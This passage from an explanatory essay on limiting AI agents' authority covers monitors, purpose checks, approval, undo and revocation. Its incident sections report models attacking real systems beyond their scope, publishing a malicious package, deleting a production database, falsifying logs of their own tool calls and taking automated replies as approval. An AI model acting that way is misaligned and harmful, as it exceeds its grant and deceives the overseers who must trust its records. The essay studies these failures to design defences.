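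Willison calls the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the disabled filters. That seems right as far as the access goes, but the models behaved differently under the same conditions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, though some of them may have lacked the skill to do so.

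The rate of nine in 43 is also unreliable because the runs affected each other. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also used a credential that an agent running another developer's model had left exposed.

### Harmful means and harmful aims

In four other incidents, the intended limit was missing. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access during hacking exercises, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

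Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope may therefore restrain one model and barely affect another, which is a good reason to put limits outside the model.

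Anthropic describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. If that is right, these models used harmful means to reach a goal that people had set. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to a harmful aim because nobody had asked the agents to fool the scorer, but they were still trying to get a passing score. None of these incidents shows an agent doing ordinary work while concealing a long-term aim of its own.

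The four incidents took place in seven runs, and Anthropic found no other case of similar severity when it searched about 481 million transcripts. This suggests such behaviour has been rare, but seven in 481 million is not a useful rate, because the model had no opportunity to attack anything in most of those transcripts.

Several of these cases involved tasks that were unsolvable or seemed to be. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and in one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An invoice agent should be able to stop and report that it can't finish, and a grant can easily include that right. This would not solve the whole problem, because some agents in AISI's exercise exceeded their permitted bounds even when they had the information they needed.

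### Tests that rank the same models differently

Companies want to know *ε* for the model they plan to use. After the summer's incidents, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, cites a test by OpenAI itself. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through the simulation.

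| Test | What it counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulations | Runs with a complete attack on outside software | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 0% |
| OpenAI's own test | How often the model went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| Anthropic's simulated copy | How often the model was willing to take severely harmful actions | Mythos 5 about 80%, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |

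Astra did much worse than Sol in AISI's simulations and much better in OpenAI's test. OpenAI also reports that, across its alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may respect the boundary in one kind of exercise and ignore it in another. A rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. Similarly, according to a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

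Another weakness of the simulations is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. In Anthropic's copy, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, but Mythos 5 had also called a real environment simulated.

AISI also tried clearer instructions, but even when these limited the task to listed local systems, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reference monitor would not have this problem, as long as the reply could not change the grant.

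A payments company can't use any of these figures as its *ε*, because they come from hacking exercises (AISI's with safeguards off) and range from 0% to 80%. They do show that the company shouldn't assume *ε* is zero just because a model did well in one test.

### Agents that attack the limits themselves

A hostile planner can exceed its limits if it can break the software that enforces them. Agents in the Hugging Face case had already learned to falsify records of their own tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always in small trials. An agent that could do the same to a payment ledger could spend its daily limit many times over, so the ledger has to be stored where the agent can't alter it.

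Newer models are also better at breaking into protected systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked models to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

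AISI had told the models to attack, so this result measures their ability to do so. The test was also easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, one Windows protection was disabled, and a network error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A payment monitor can be far smaller than a company network, which leaves less to attack, but it has to run on a machine that usually belongs to a network.

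Let *f* be the chance that a hostile planner gets past the monitor, and *V* the amount it could then reach. If it takes the permitted maximum whenever it fails to get past, the expected loss from a hostile grant is

(1 − *f*)*W*(*G*) + *fV*.

With a ceiling of $100,000 and $2,000,000 in the account, the expected loss is $119,000 if *f* is 1% and $290,000 if *f* is 10%. At 10%, more than two thirds of the expected loss comes from the monitor failing, so lowering the daily limit further would help less than protecting the monitor.

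Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. That gives the payments company a reason to reduce *V* as well as *f*. It could keep $150,000 in the account the monitor uses and the rest at another bank. Even with *f* at 10%, the expected loss from a hostile grant would then be $105,000, provided nothing the agent can reach can refill the account.

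## Checks on whether an action serves the task

By keeping most of its money at another bank, the company limits what it can lose if its monitor fails. But the agent could still pay an approved supplier the $5,000 it is allowed to spend, for no good reason. Several research groups therefore propose allowing an action only if the agent has permission to take it and it serves the task the user requested.

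The idea is older than AI agents. Privacy laws often allow the use of data only for certain purposes, and *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes a definition of acting for a purpose. In its example, a physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. US health-privacy law allows this for treatment, but he may be doing it for profit. Under the paper's definition, the referral is for treatment only if the physician chose it while planning how to treat the patient. An action must also contribute to its purpose. If the X-ray already shows the problem clearly, the physician can diagnose it without the referral, so the referral isn't for diagnosis.

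An auditor sees only what the physician did. The auditor can prove a violation if no good treatment plan would include the referral, but can never be sure that the referral was for treatment, even if it could have been.

### The action test and the task test

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, apply purpose to agents through two yes-or-no tests. Let *o* be the task the user asked for, *T* the agent's actions and their results so far, and *a* the action it proposes next. The test of action alignment is

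*H*ₐ(*a*, *T*, *o*) = 1 if *a* serves *o*, given what has happened so far, and 0 otherwise.

The test of task alignment is

*H*ₜᵣ(*T*, *o*) = 1 if the run so far is consistent with pursuing *o*, and 0 otherwise.

(Neither is related to *H*(*G*), the set of sequences that a grant allows.) Task alignment also requires that the agent be permitted to take on the task. Siu and colleagues call the tests oracles, meaning ideal functions that a real system can only approximate.

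They also use a set *R* of permissions, where (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* means that *x* may access *y*. With these pieces they separate three failures:

| Failure | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | (user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R* | An employee with no access to salary data asks an agent that has access to list everyone's pay |
| Task drift | *H*ₜᵣ = 0 | An agent told to order ingredients for a recipe starts shopping for a skillet |
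| Capability misuse | *H*ₐ = 0, although *H*ₜᵣ = 1 and the agent has permission | An agent told to suggest recipes looks up the user's medical records |

"Capability" in the last row means any ability to act, not a reference of the kind Hardy described.

A monitor can detect the confused deputy by looking up two entries in *R*. Detecting the other two failures requires judging what serves a task, and people could disagree about the examples. For instance, the agent checked the medical records for dietary restrictions, and a user with a nut allergy might be glad it did.

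This definition of the confused deputy is narrower than the one used so far, because it covers only requests from the agent's own user. The framework would class the stranger's doctored invoice as indirect prompt injection, which requires an unauthenticated source and an action with *H*ₐ = 0. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, describes indirect prompt injection as the confused deputy problem in agent form, which is closer to Hardy's use of the term.

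The framework's combined rule for a secure action has a flaw. The rule requires both tests to return 1 and every data flow to be permitted. It also requires each source that prompted the action to be authenticated, unless *H*ₐ = 1. This exception lets an agent follow a website's recipe when it says to bake at 350°F. But the rule already requires *H*ₐ = 1, so the exception always applies and the source requirement never blocks an action. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They count this as a violation even though both tests return 1, but their formula would allow it. A check on each field, like IntentCap's, could let the page set the oven temperature but not the payment card.

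### Freeing storage by deleting a database

In the main example in *Position*, a coding agent that has to fix a storage overflow runs `rm -rf /production/database/`, which deletes the production database. The agent passes the task test because it is still trying to free space. It fails the action test because permission to reclaim space doesn't extend to destroying the database, so the failure is capability misuse. If the agent had given up on the storage problem and set out to destroy data, the same command would be task drift.

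Deleting the database does free space, probably more than deleting old logs would, so it would belong in a good plan if free space were the only goal. The action test gives the right answer only if *o* includes things the user never said, such as that the company wants to keep its data.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, makes this requirement explicit. An aligned action must follow from the user's instruction, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task, though it may be inefficient or fail. The condition on consequences rules out deleting the database, but the check has to run before anyone can see the consequences. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging, and a judge with the same mistaken belief would have approved the deletion.

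The task test can't prevent a sudden disaster of this kind, because it covers only what the agent has already done. Before the deletion, the agent may have done nothing except check how full the disk is, so *H*ₜᵣ is 1 whatever the agent intends. The test returns 0 only after the database is gone. The distinction between misuse and drift is more useful for investigating what went wrong, or for stopping an agent that drifts over many steps.

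The action test can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the repository accessible to everyone. Each action may serve its task, but together they expose the file.

### AIRGuard step by step

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, built a monitor that checks each action against the task. Text that the agent reads may inform its decisions, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an effect on the outside world. Suppose that the storage agent may delete files under `/var/log`, where the system keeps its logs, until the task ends. If it proposes to delete the database, AIRGuard would proceed as follows:

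1. It translates the command into a standard form that gives the kind of action, the target, the expected effect and whatever most directly led the agent to propose it, such as a troubleshooting page.
2. It labels that source and the target by how far it trusts them. An unknown web page gets less trust than a verified code repository.
3. It compares the action with a record of the agent's authority, which states who granted it, to whom, for which actions and targets, and for how long. A web page can't be the grantor. The authority for one step may be narrower than the authority for the whole task, but never wider.
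4. If the action is sensitive, it estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high. The estimate considers whether the task needs the effect and whether the action resembles a known attack.
5. It chooses a response: allow, audit, ask the user, inspect, sandbox, quarantine or block.
6. It records the action and the decision in a ledger, and looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network.

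The database is outside `/var/log`, so the third step is enough to keep AIRGuard from simply allowing the deletion, even if the risk estimate is low. If the user had let the agent delete anything on the disk, the deletion would pass the third step, and the database's safety would depend on the risk estimate.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, which use add-on "skills" and helper files, and 50 legitimate tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 legitimate tasks in areas such as finance, law and telecoms. Each cell gives the result without and with AIRGuard:

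| Model | AgentTrap, attack success | AgentTrap, utility | DTAP-150, attack success | DTAP-150, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% / 3.3% | 88% / 84% | 18% / 6% | 94% / 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% / 5.5% | 88% / 84% | 7% / 1% | 90% / 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% / 8.8% | 94% / 90% | 22% / 4% | 86% / 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% / 9.9% | 94% / 94% | 27% / 3% | 90% / 78% |

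AIRGuard lowered attack success in every case, though by only four attacks for GPT-5.4-mini on AgentTrap. On DTAP-150, it reduced utility by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two other monitors reduced it more. ARGUS, which also appeared in the task-tampering tests, left utility at 52 to 60%, and MELON, which reruns the agent with part of its input masked and compares the tool calls, left it at 42 to 52%. On AgentTrap, MELON usually preserved slightly more utility than AIRGuard but let through at least twice as many attacks.

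Putting AIRGuard's policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it reduced attack success on DTAP-150 from 22% to 17%, while the full monitor reduced it to 4%.

It is less clear how much of this came from judging purpose. In one case study, a helper script would have inserted a hidden note into a slide deck. AIRGuard blocked the script because the agent had authority to read, write and respond but not to run programs. The agent then reported that it couldn't complete the task. Other case studies describe actions that also fell outside the granted authority, and Qin and colleagues leave consistent use of the model-based risk estimate to future work. The results may therefore be better evidence for granting narrow authority than for judging purpose.

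On AgentTrap, 17 attacks on the two GPT models got past AIRGuard. In 11 of them, AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive action as part of an attack. The tests involve attacks, so they don't measure how well AIRGuard catches an agent's own mistakes.

### What a monitor can learn by watching

Some of these limits apply to any monitor. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is a step *i* such that

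σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ.

Under this kind of rule, every bad run breaks the rule at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. AIRGuard's rule about secrets and the network is of the same kind, and so is a spending limit.

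A rule that the seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for is not a safety property. However long the customer has waited, the goods may still come, so the monitor can never declare a violation. A company can often avoid this problem by changing the order of events. "No payment until the warehouse has recorded the delivery" is a safety property, and a monitor with access to the warehouse's records can enforce it. Later research found that monitors can enforce some additional policies if they can hold back or insert actions instead of only stopping the program.

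The monitor must also be able to tell good runs from bad ones. Basin (2012) and his co-authors put Schneider's condition plainly: inspecting the sequence of actions has to be enough to decide whether it complies. Let *r*(*x*) be the record that a monitor has of run *x*. Suppose that the agent acts for a proper purpose in run *x* and an improper one in run *y*. If

*r*(*x*) = *r*(*y*),

the monitor has to treat both runs the same way. An invoice agent might pay the printing firm because the paper arrived, or because it wants to favour the firm. Both payments can leave exactly the same record.

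Adding facts to the record can help tell some of these runs apart. The warehouse can supply a delivery note, and an account database can show who owns an account. It is harder to find out whether a stranger's email influenced the payment, because that depends on what the agent would have done without the email. Schneider points out that whether information flows from one variable to another depends on other possible runs, so no rule about single runs captures it exactly. Information-flow systems therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

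The planner's reason for acting is even harder to check. A monitor could read the planner's written reasoning, but a hostile planner can write any reason, and Siu and colleagues warn that such reasoning may also be rationalised after the fact. The most direct evidence of purpose is therefore among the least reliable. In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues told the judging model to prefer saved files and server records to the agent's own final summary. This is a sensible way to establish what an agent did, but it doesn't show why the agent did it.

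*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) gives a more modest check, which verifies that a person may perform the action for the stated purpose and that the purpose can be achieved. For example, the system could refuse access to a patient's file "for billing" if the workflow no longer allows anyone to issue a bill. Like the hospital's auditor, this check can catch a false purpose only if that purpose is impossible to achieve.

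### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and people can read and test it before the agent starts, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. Siu and colleagues observe that a list of allowed actions can serve as an action test if somebody writes down every pairing of action and task. With 50 tools and 200 kinds of task, that is 10,000 decisions, not counting any about the arguments passed to each tool.

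SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, suggests a simpler rule. When a user makes a request, software outside the model signs a digest of the request together with the operation it calls for. Each tool refuses any operation that doesn't match the digest. If the user asked for a summary of a PDF, hidden text in the PDF can't make the agent change a customer's email address. But somebody still has to translate each request into an operation. If "Pay the week's invoices" becomes "send payments", a payment based on an altered invoice would pass the check.

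A language model can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that should request $30 from someone but proposes to send money instead. In another case, the agent decides to pay overdue tickets, though the user never told it to. A model that compares each action with the user's words could catch both errors.

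Even a fairly accurate judge can be disruptive if it checks every step. Suppose it wrongly objects to 1% of legitimate actions and a task takes 50 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The judge also needs to know the context, because the action alone doesn't show whether something is wrong. One member of Siu's team thought of a plausible legitimate reason for each of the 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar benchmark for web agents. For instance, a user might want to forward a login code to a trusted partner. But some of the surrounding text may come from an attacker.

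Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results to support alignment checks. An injection detector and a tool filter cut attack success by 86% and 88%, while marking untrusted text or repeating the user's prompt cut it by at most 28%. These results are weak evidence for judging actions by their purpose, because an injection detector can work by spotting suspicious text without considering what the task requires. The detector also reduced utility from 69.0% to 41.5%.

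Attackers can also adapt to a model judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve earlier defences and defeated most of them. Not all of those defences judged an action's purpose, but a purpose judge is also a model that reads text an attacker may have influenced. AIRGuard was tested only against the benchmarks' own attacks.

A company can limit the damage from a bad judge by letting it refuse actions but never authorise them. Let *A*(*G*) be the actions that the grant allows and *J* the actions that the judge approves. The monitor then allows only

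*A*(*G*) ∩ *J* ⊆ *A*(*G*).

Even if an attacker controls the judge completely, the loss can't exceed *W*(*G*), though the attacker could stop the work by making the judge refuse everything. Likewise, AIRGuard's risk estimate can only make the response stricter. The company would lose this benefit if it raised the payment limit because it expected the judge to catch any misuse.

*MetaPermit* (2026) combines the two approaches differently. A model labels each tool call as direct, prerequisite, supporting or misaligned, according to how it relates to the user's intent. It also labels the call's input as aligned or misaligned. The access-control system then uses these labels as attributes in its decisions. If the software can't read the model's answer, it treats the call as high-risk and misaligned, but this default doesn't protect against an answer that is readable and wrong.

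### Valid requests made for invalid reasons

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, has published a draft on this problem by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*. They describe the threat as "the valid request made for an invalid reason". They are concerned with systems that work as designed and keep running after the reason for an authorisation has changed or disappeared.

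The draft sorts failures into five categories. Authority may be too broad, leave no adequate record, go unchecked at the moment of action, rest on faulty authentication, or be open to misinterpretation. The last category includes instructions that an agent carries out correctly but not as the person meant them, as when a friend sent out for milk brings back the wrong kind. One enforcement failure is "ghost execution", in which credentials keep working after the task that justified them has ended.

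Bucci and colleagues propose an "intent gateway" that would check each action as it happens. It would verify that the task is still active, that the chain of delegation is intact, and that the person behind the request can still endorse it, since an agent may go on acting for someone who has fallen ill. Their draft sets out requirements for such a gateway but doesn't report tests of one.

A narrower grant often makes it unnecessary to check the agent's purpose. A token for one payment can't be used again after the payment, and Portico's handles stop working when the relevant part of the task ends, so nobody has to decide whether the agent's reason is still valid. An agent that can delete only old logs can't delete the database, whether it is deceived, mistaken or hostile. Schneider argues more generally that a richer description of the minimum access a program needs lets the principle of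 least privilege separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones more precisely. The draft partly supports this approach, because its first category is excessive scope and it calls for every delegation to stay within the authority of whoever delegates.

Siu and colleagues object that least privilege restricts what an agent can do without verifying that its actions suit the current task. This is true when a good action and a bad one need the same right, as when an agent pays invoices or edits code. Even then, the monitor may need to check facts more than the agent's reasons. If the company's records show that it owes the money, the planner's reason for paying matters little. A monitor that compares records is also easier to test than one that judges motives.

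Purpose matters in its own right when the same action is acceptable for one reason and wrong for another. The shop agent's $12 price, for example, could reflect either costs or price-fixing. An agreement with a competitor may not appear in any record the monitor can read. In that case the shop's owner, much like the hospital's auditor, can identify prices that her costs could not explain but can't be sure about the others.

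## Approval, limits, recovery and audit

Companies have always had to trust people who could misuse their authority. A bookkeeper can pay a friend's firm for work it never did, and her employer can't detect her motives any better than a monitor can detect a planner's. Employers therefore arrange the work so that one dishonest or careless person can do only limited harm and somebody else is likely to notice it.

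### Clark and Wilson's model

In an April 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned these habits into a model for computer systems. They argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need to keep their records correct. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers a meeting about their paper that October. It sums up their policy as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

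A well-formed transaction is a procedure that changes records only in ways that keep them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a payment reduces the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. Nobody edits the balance directly. Instead, the system keeps a list of triples,

(user, procedure, data),

each of which lets one user run one procedure on particular records. The payments agent could hold a capability to a procedure called "pay against an order", and none to the bank account or the ledger. That procedure would compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, send the money and record the payment.

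Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive act. One employee authorises an order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment. The company would then pay for goods that never arrived only if both the invoice and the delivery record were false, so two people would have to conspire or make matching mistakes. Clark and Wilson also require that the people who certify a procedure can't run it. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own payment rules.

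This protection disappears if the agent can also raise orders or confirm deliveries, because it could then produce all the evidence the payment procedure checks. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Clark and Wilson's approach, like a narrow grant, suits payments better than code.

### Human approval

Approval lowers the probability that a harmful action goes ahead. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the payments agent, with its limits of $5,000 a payment and $20,000 a day for five days, this depends on what triggers the approval:

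| A person must approve | Most the agent can send unapproved in a day | In five days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Any single payment above $2,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Anything that takes the day's total above $5,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Anything that takes the whole grant's total above $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The rule on single payments doesn't reduce the maximum the agent can spend in a day, because it can still reach the daily limit with ten payments of $2,000. A threshold of $2,000 a day for each supplier wouldn't reduce it either, because the agent could pay ten suppliers. The threshold has to apply to the daily total across all suppliers.

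Even then, the lower figures hold only if the approver refuses bad payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent were approving 97% of its permission prompts by August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness.

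In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated classifier, which evaluates each command instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

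The testers' own work wasn't at stake, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

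Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a milder change among people reviewing code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between each reviewer's early and late reviews, the overall approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise more to habit under a growing workload than to justified trust. Reviewers still withheld approval in most of their later reviews.

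Reading an approval prompt carefully isn't enough if it leaves out the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program. A malicious component in the project uses the build to read the user's secret login key. The prompt shows only the familiar command, so even a careful user would probably approve it.

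OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination. For a payment, the approval screen could show the supplier, the order, the delivery record and the day's total. The monitor should take these details from the company's records, not from the planner. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) warns that a well-written explanation can lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence.

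People may also decide better when they get fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections presumably concerned how to do the work rather than safety, but they show that users were reading the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, similarly suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting, then take low-risk actions without a prompt.

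Suppose the company requires approval once the day's payments pass $5,000, and the finance manager notices bad payments as rarely as the testers noticed bad commands. A hostile agent that asks once a day to send the remaining $15,000 has a 48% chance (0.864⁵) of getting approval on all five days. The manager should do better than the testers, because she gets five requests a week and has the orders in front of her. But if she noticed bad payments only as often as the testers noticed bad commands after 50 prompts, the agent's chance would be 77%.

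### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit, such as the $20,000 daily limit on payments, reduces harm even when nobody is paying attention. Besides the counting problems described earlier, such a limit can block legitimate work. If the agent pays $20,000 of false invoices on Monday morning, it can't pay genuine ones for the rest of the day.

Companies are therefore tempted to set the daily limit high enough for their busiest day. If this company owes $20,000 a day at the end of the month but only $4,000 a day otherwise, varying the limit to match would cut the total that a five-day grant allows at other times of the month from $100,000 to $20,000.

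Limits based on counting work less well for secrets. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, the limit depends on what the agent has already read. Silverlock calls this a "trust ratchet" because the agent's authority can only shrink during a task.

His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At first the agent can also open support cases with the processor. When it requests the report, the monitor removes that ability before releasing the report. A ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do so, the monitor blocks the attempt. The summary can contain only a status and some totals, with no free text.

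Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, a summary format that allows too much, or a route the monitor doesn't cover. Broad rules would also block harmless work. He describes a design and reports no tests of it.

### Undoing an action, or delaying it

Reversibility makes harm less permanent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

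- Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A completed payment does not meet the last two conditions, because the supplier has the money and must cooperate to return it. A leaked customer list also does not meet the last condition, and a backup does not help because the company never lost its own copy.

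Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. These are draft labels for each tool's broadest effect, so many individual calls would be easier to reverse. The labels are also uncertain, because Sufi agreed with only 75 of 148 when he reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Where he disagreed, he usually judged the action harder to undo than the draft label indicated.

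Waghmare and Sufi tested a monitor that requests approval only when an action is hard to undo, as a way to reduce approval fatigue, on recorded runs from AgentDojo and another benchmark. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the monitor would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a simple rule of requesting it before every write. On these tasks, the monitor would not have reduced the number of requests.

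Undo works best for files. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent losses, though people may be more likely to report serious losses. The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots, so the agent can see what each command changed and undo those changes.

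Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent took the damage to be part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less of the user's time. YoloFS can't undo a read, so it controls access to sensitive files in advance. Its final safeguard is again review by a person, who can suffer from the same fatigue.

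Restoring an old state can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second writer edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's work. A merge kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

Systems outside the company's control may offer no way to restore a saved copy. A program can then try a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one, such as cancelling a purchase. *POLAR* (2026) traces recent agent systems of this kind to a database technique that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each action and, when a task fails, compensates in reverse order without prompting the model for instructions. The order matters because later actions may depend on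 earlier ones.

Compensation works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out about one such system. The paper also describes how recovery can cause harm. If the connection fails during a payment, the agent may not know whether the bank received the instruction. Sending it again is safe only if the agent has evidence that the payment never happened, or if the bank recognises duplicates. Otherwise the bank may pay the supplier twice.

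Payments are easier to cancel before the money leaves. Suppose the monitor holds each payment for 24 hours, and the bookkeeper checks the queue only on Friday evening. A hostile agent that spends the full $20,000 during office hours each weekday will have sent $80,000 by then, and she can cancel only Friday's $20,000. If she checks every evening, she sees every payment before it leaves. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, where the loss became obvious the next morning.

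A hold also delays legitimate payments, so the company will want an exception for urgent ones. Someone other than the agent has to decide which payments are urgent, or the agent could avoid the hold by calling any payment urgent.

### Monitoring and revocation

Monitoring with revocation shortens the period during which an agent can do harm. If revocation takes effect *t* days after the misuse begins, the payments agent can take at most

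$20,000 × min(*t*, 5).

Revoking the agent's authority after one day therefore cuts the maximum loss from $100,000 to $20,000, assuming someone is certain to notice the misuse within that day. If a check each evening has a 50% chance of catching it, the average loss is $38,750, and the agent still has a 6% chance of taking the full $100,000.

If each grant expired after one day, the company could get the $20,000 ceiling without having to detect anything, but somebody would have to review the payments before each renewal. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, treats revocation after every task as promising but unsettled. Such frequent revocation is least convenient for recurring work, which is one of the main reasons people use agents.

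Revoking access can also take several steps. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a token working in another service, while cancelling the token doesn't stop work already underway. If the bookkeeper shuts down the payments agent, she also has to cancel the token, because a helper that already holds it might go on paying suppliers. She then has to check what has left the account, because the bank may still process payments in its queue.

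False alarms are another problem, because stopping the agent also stops genuine payments. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. However, the agent may keep its authority until a person decides.

### Audit

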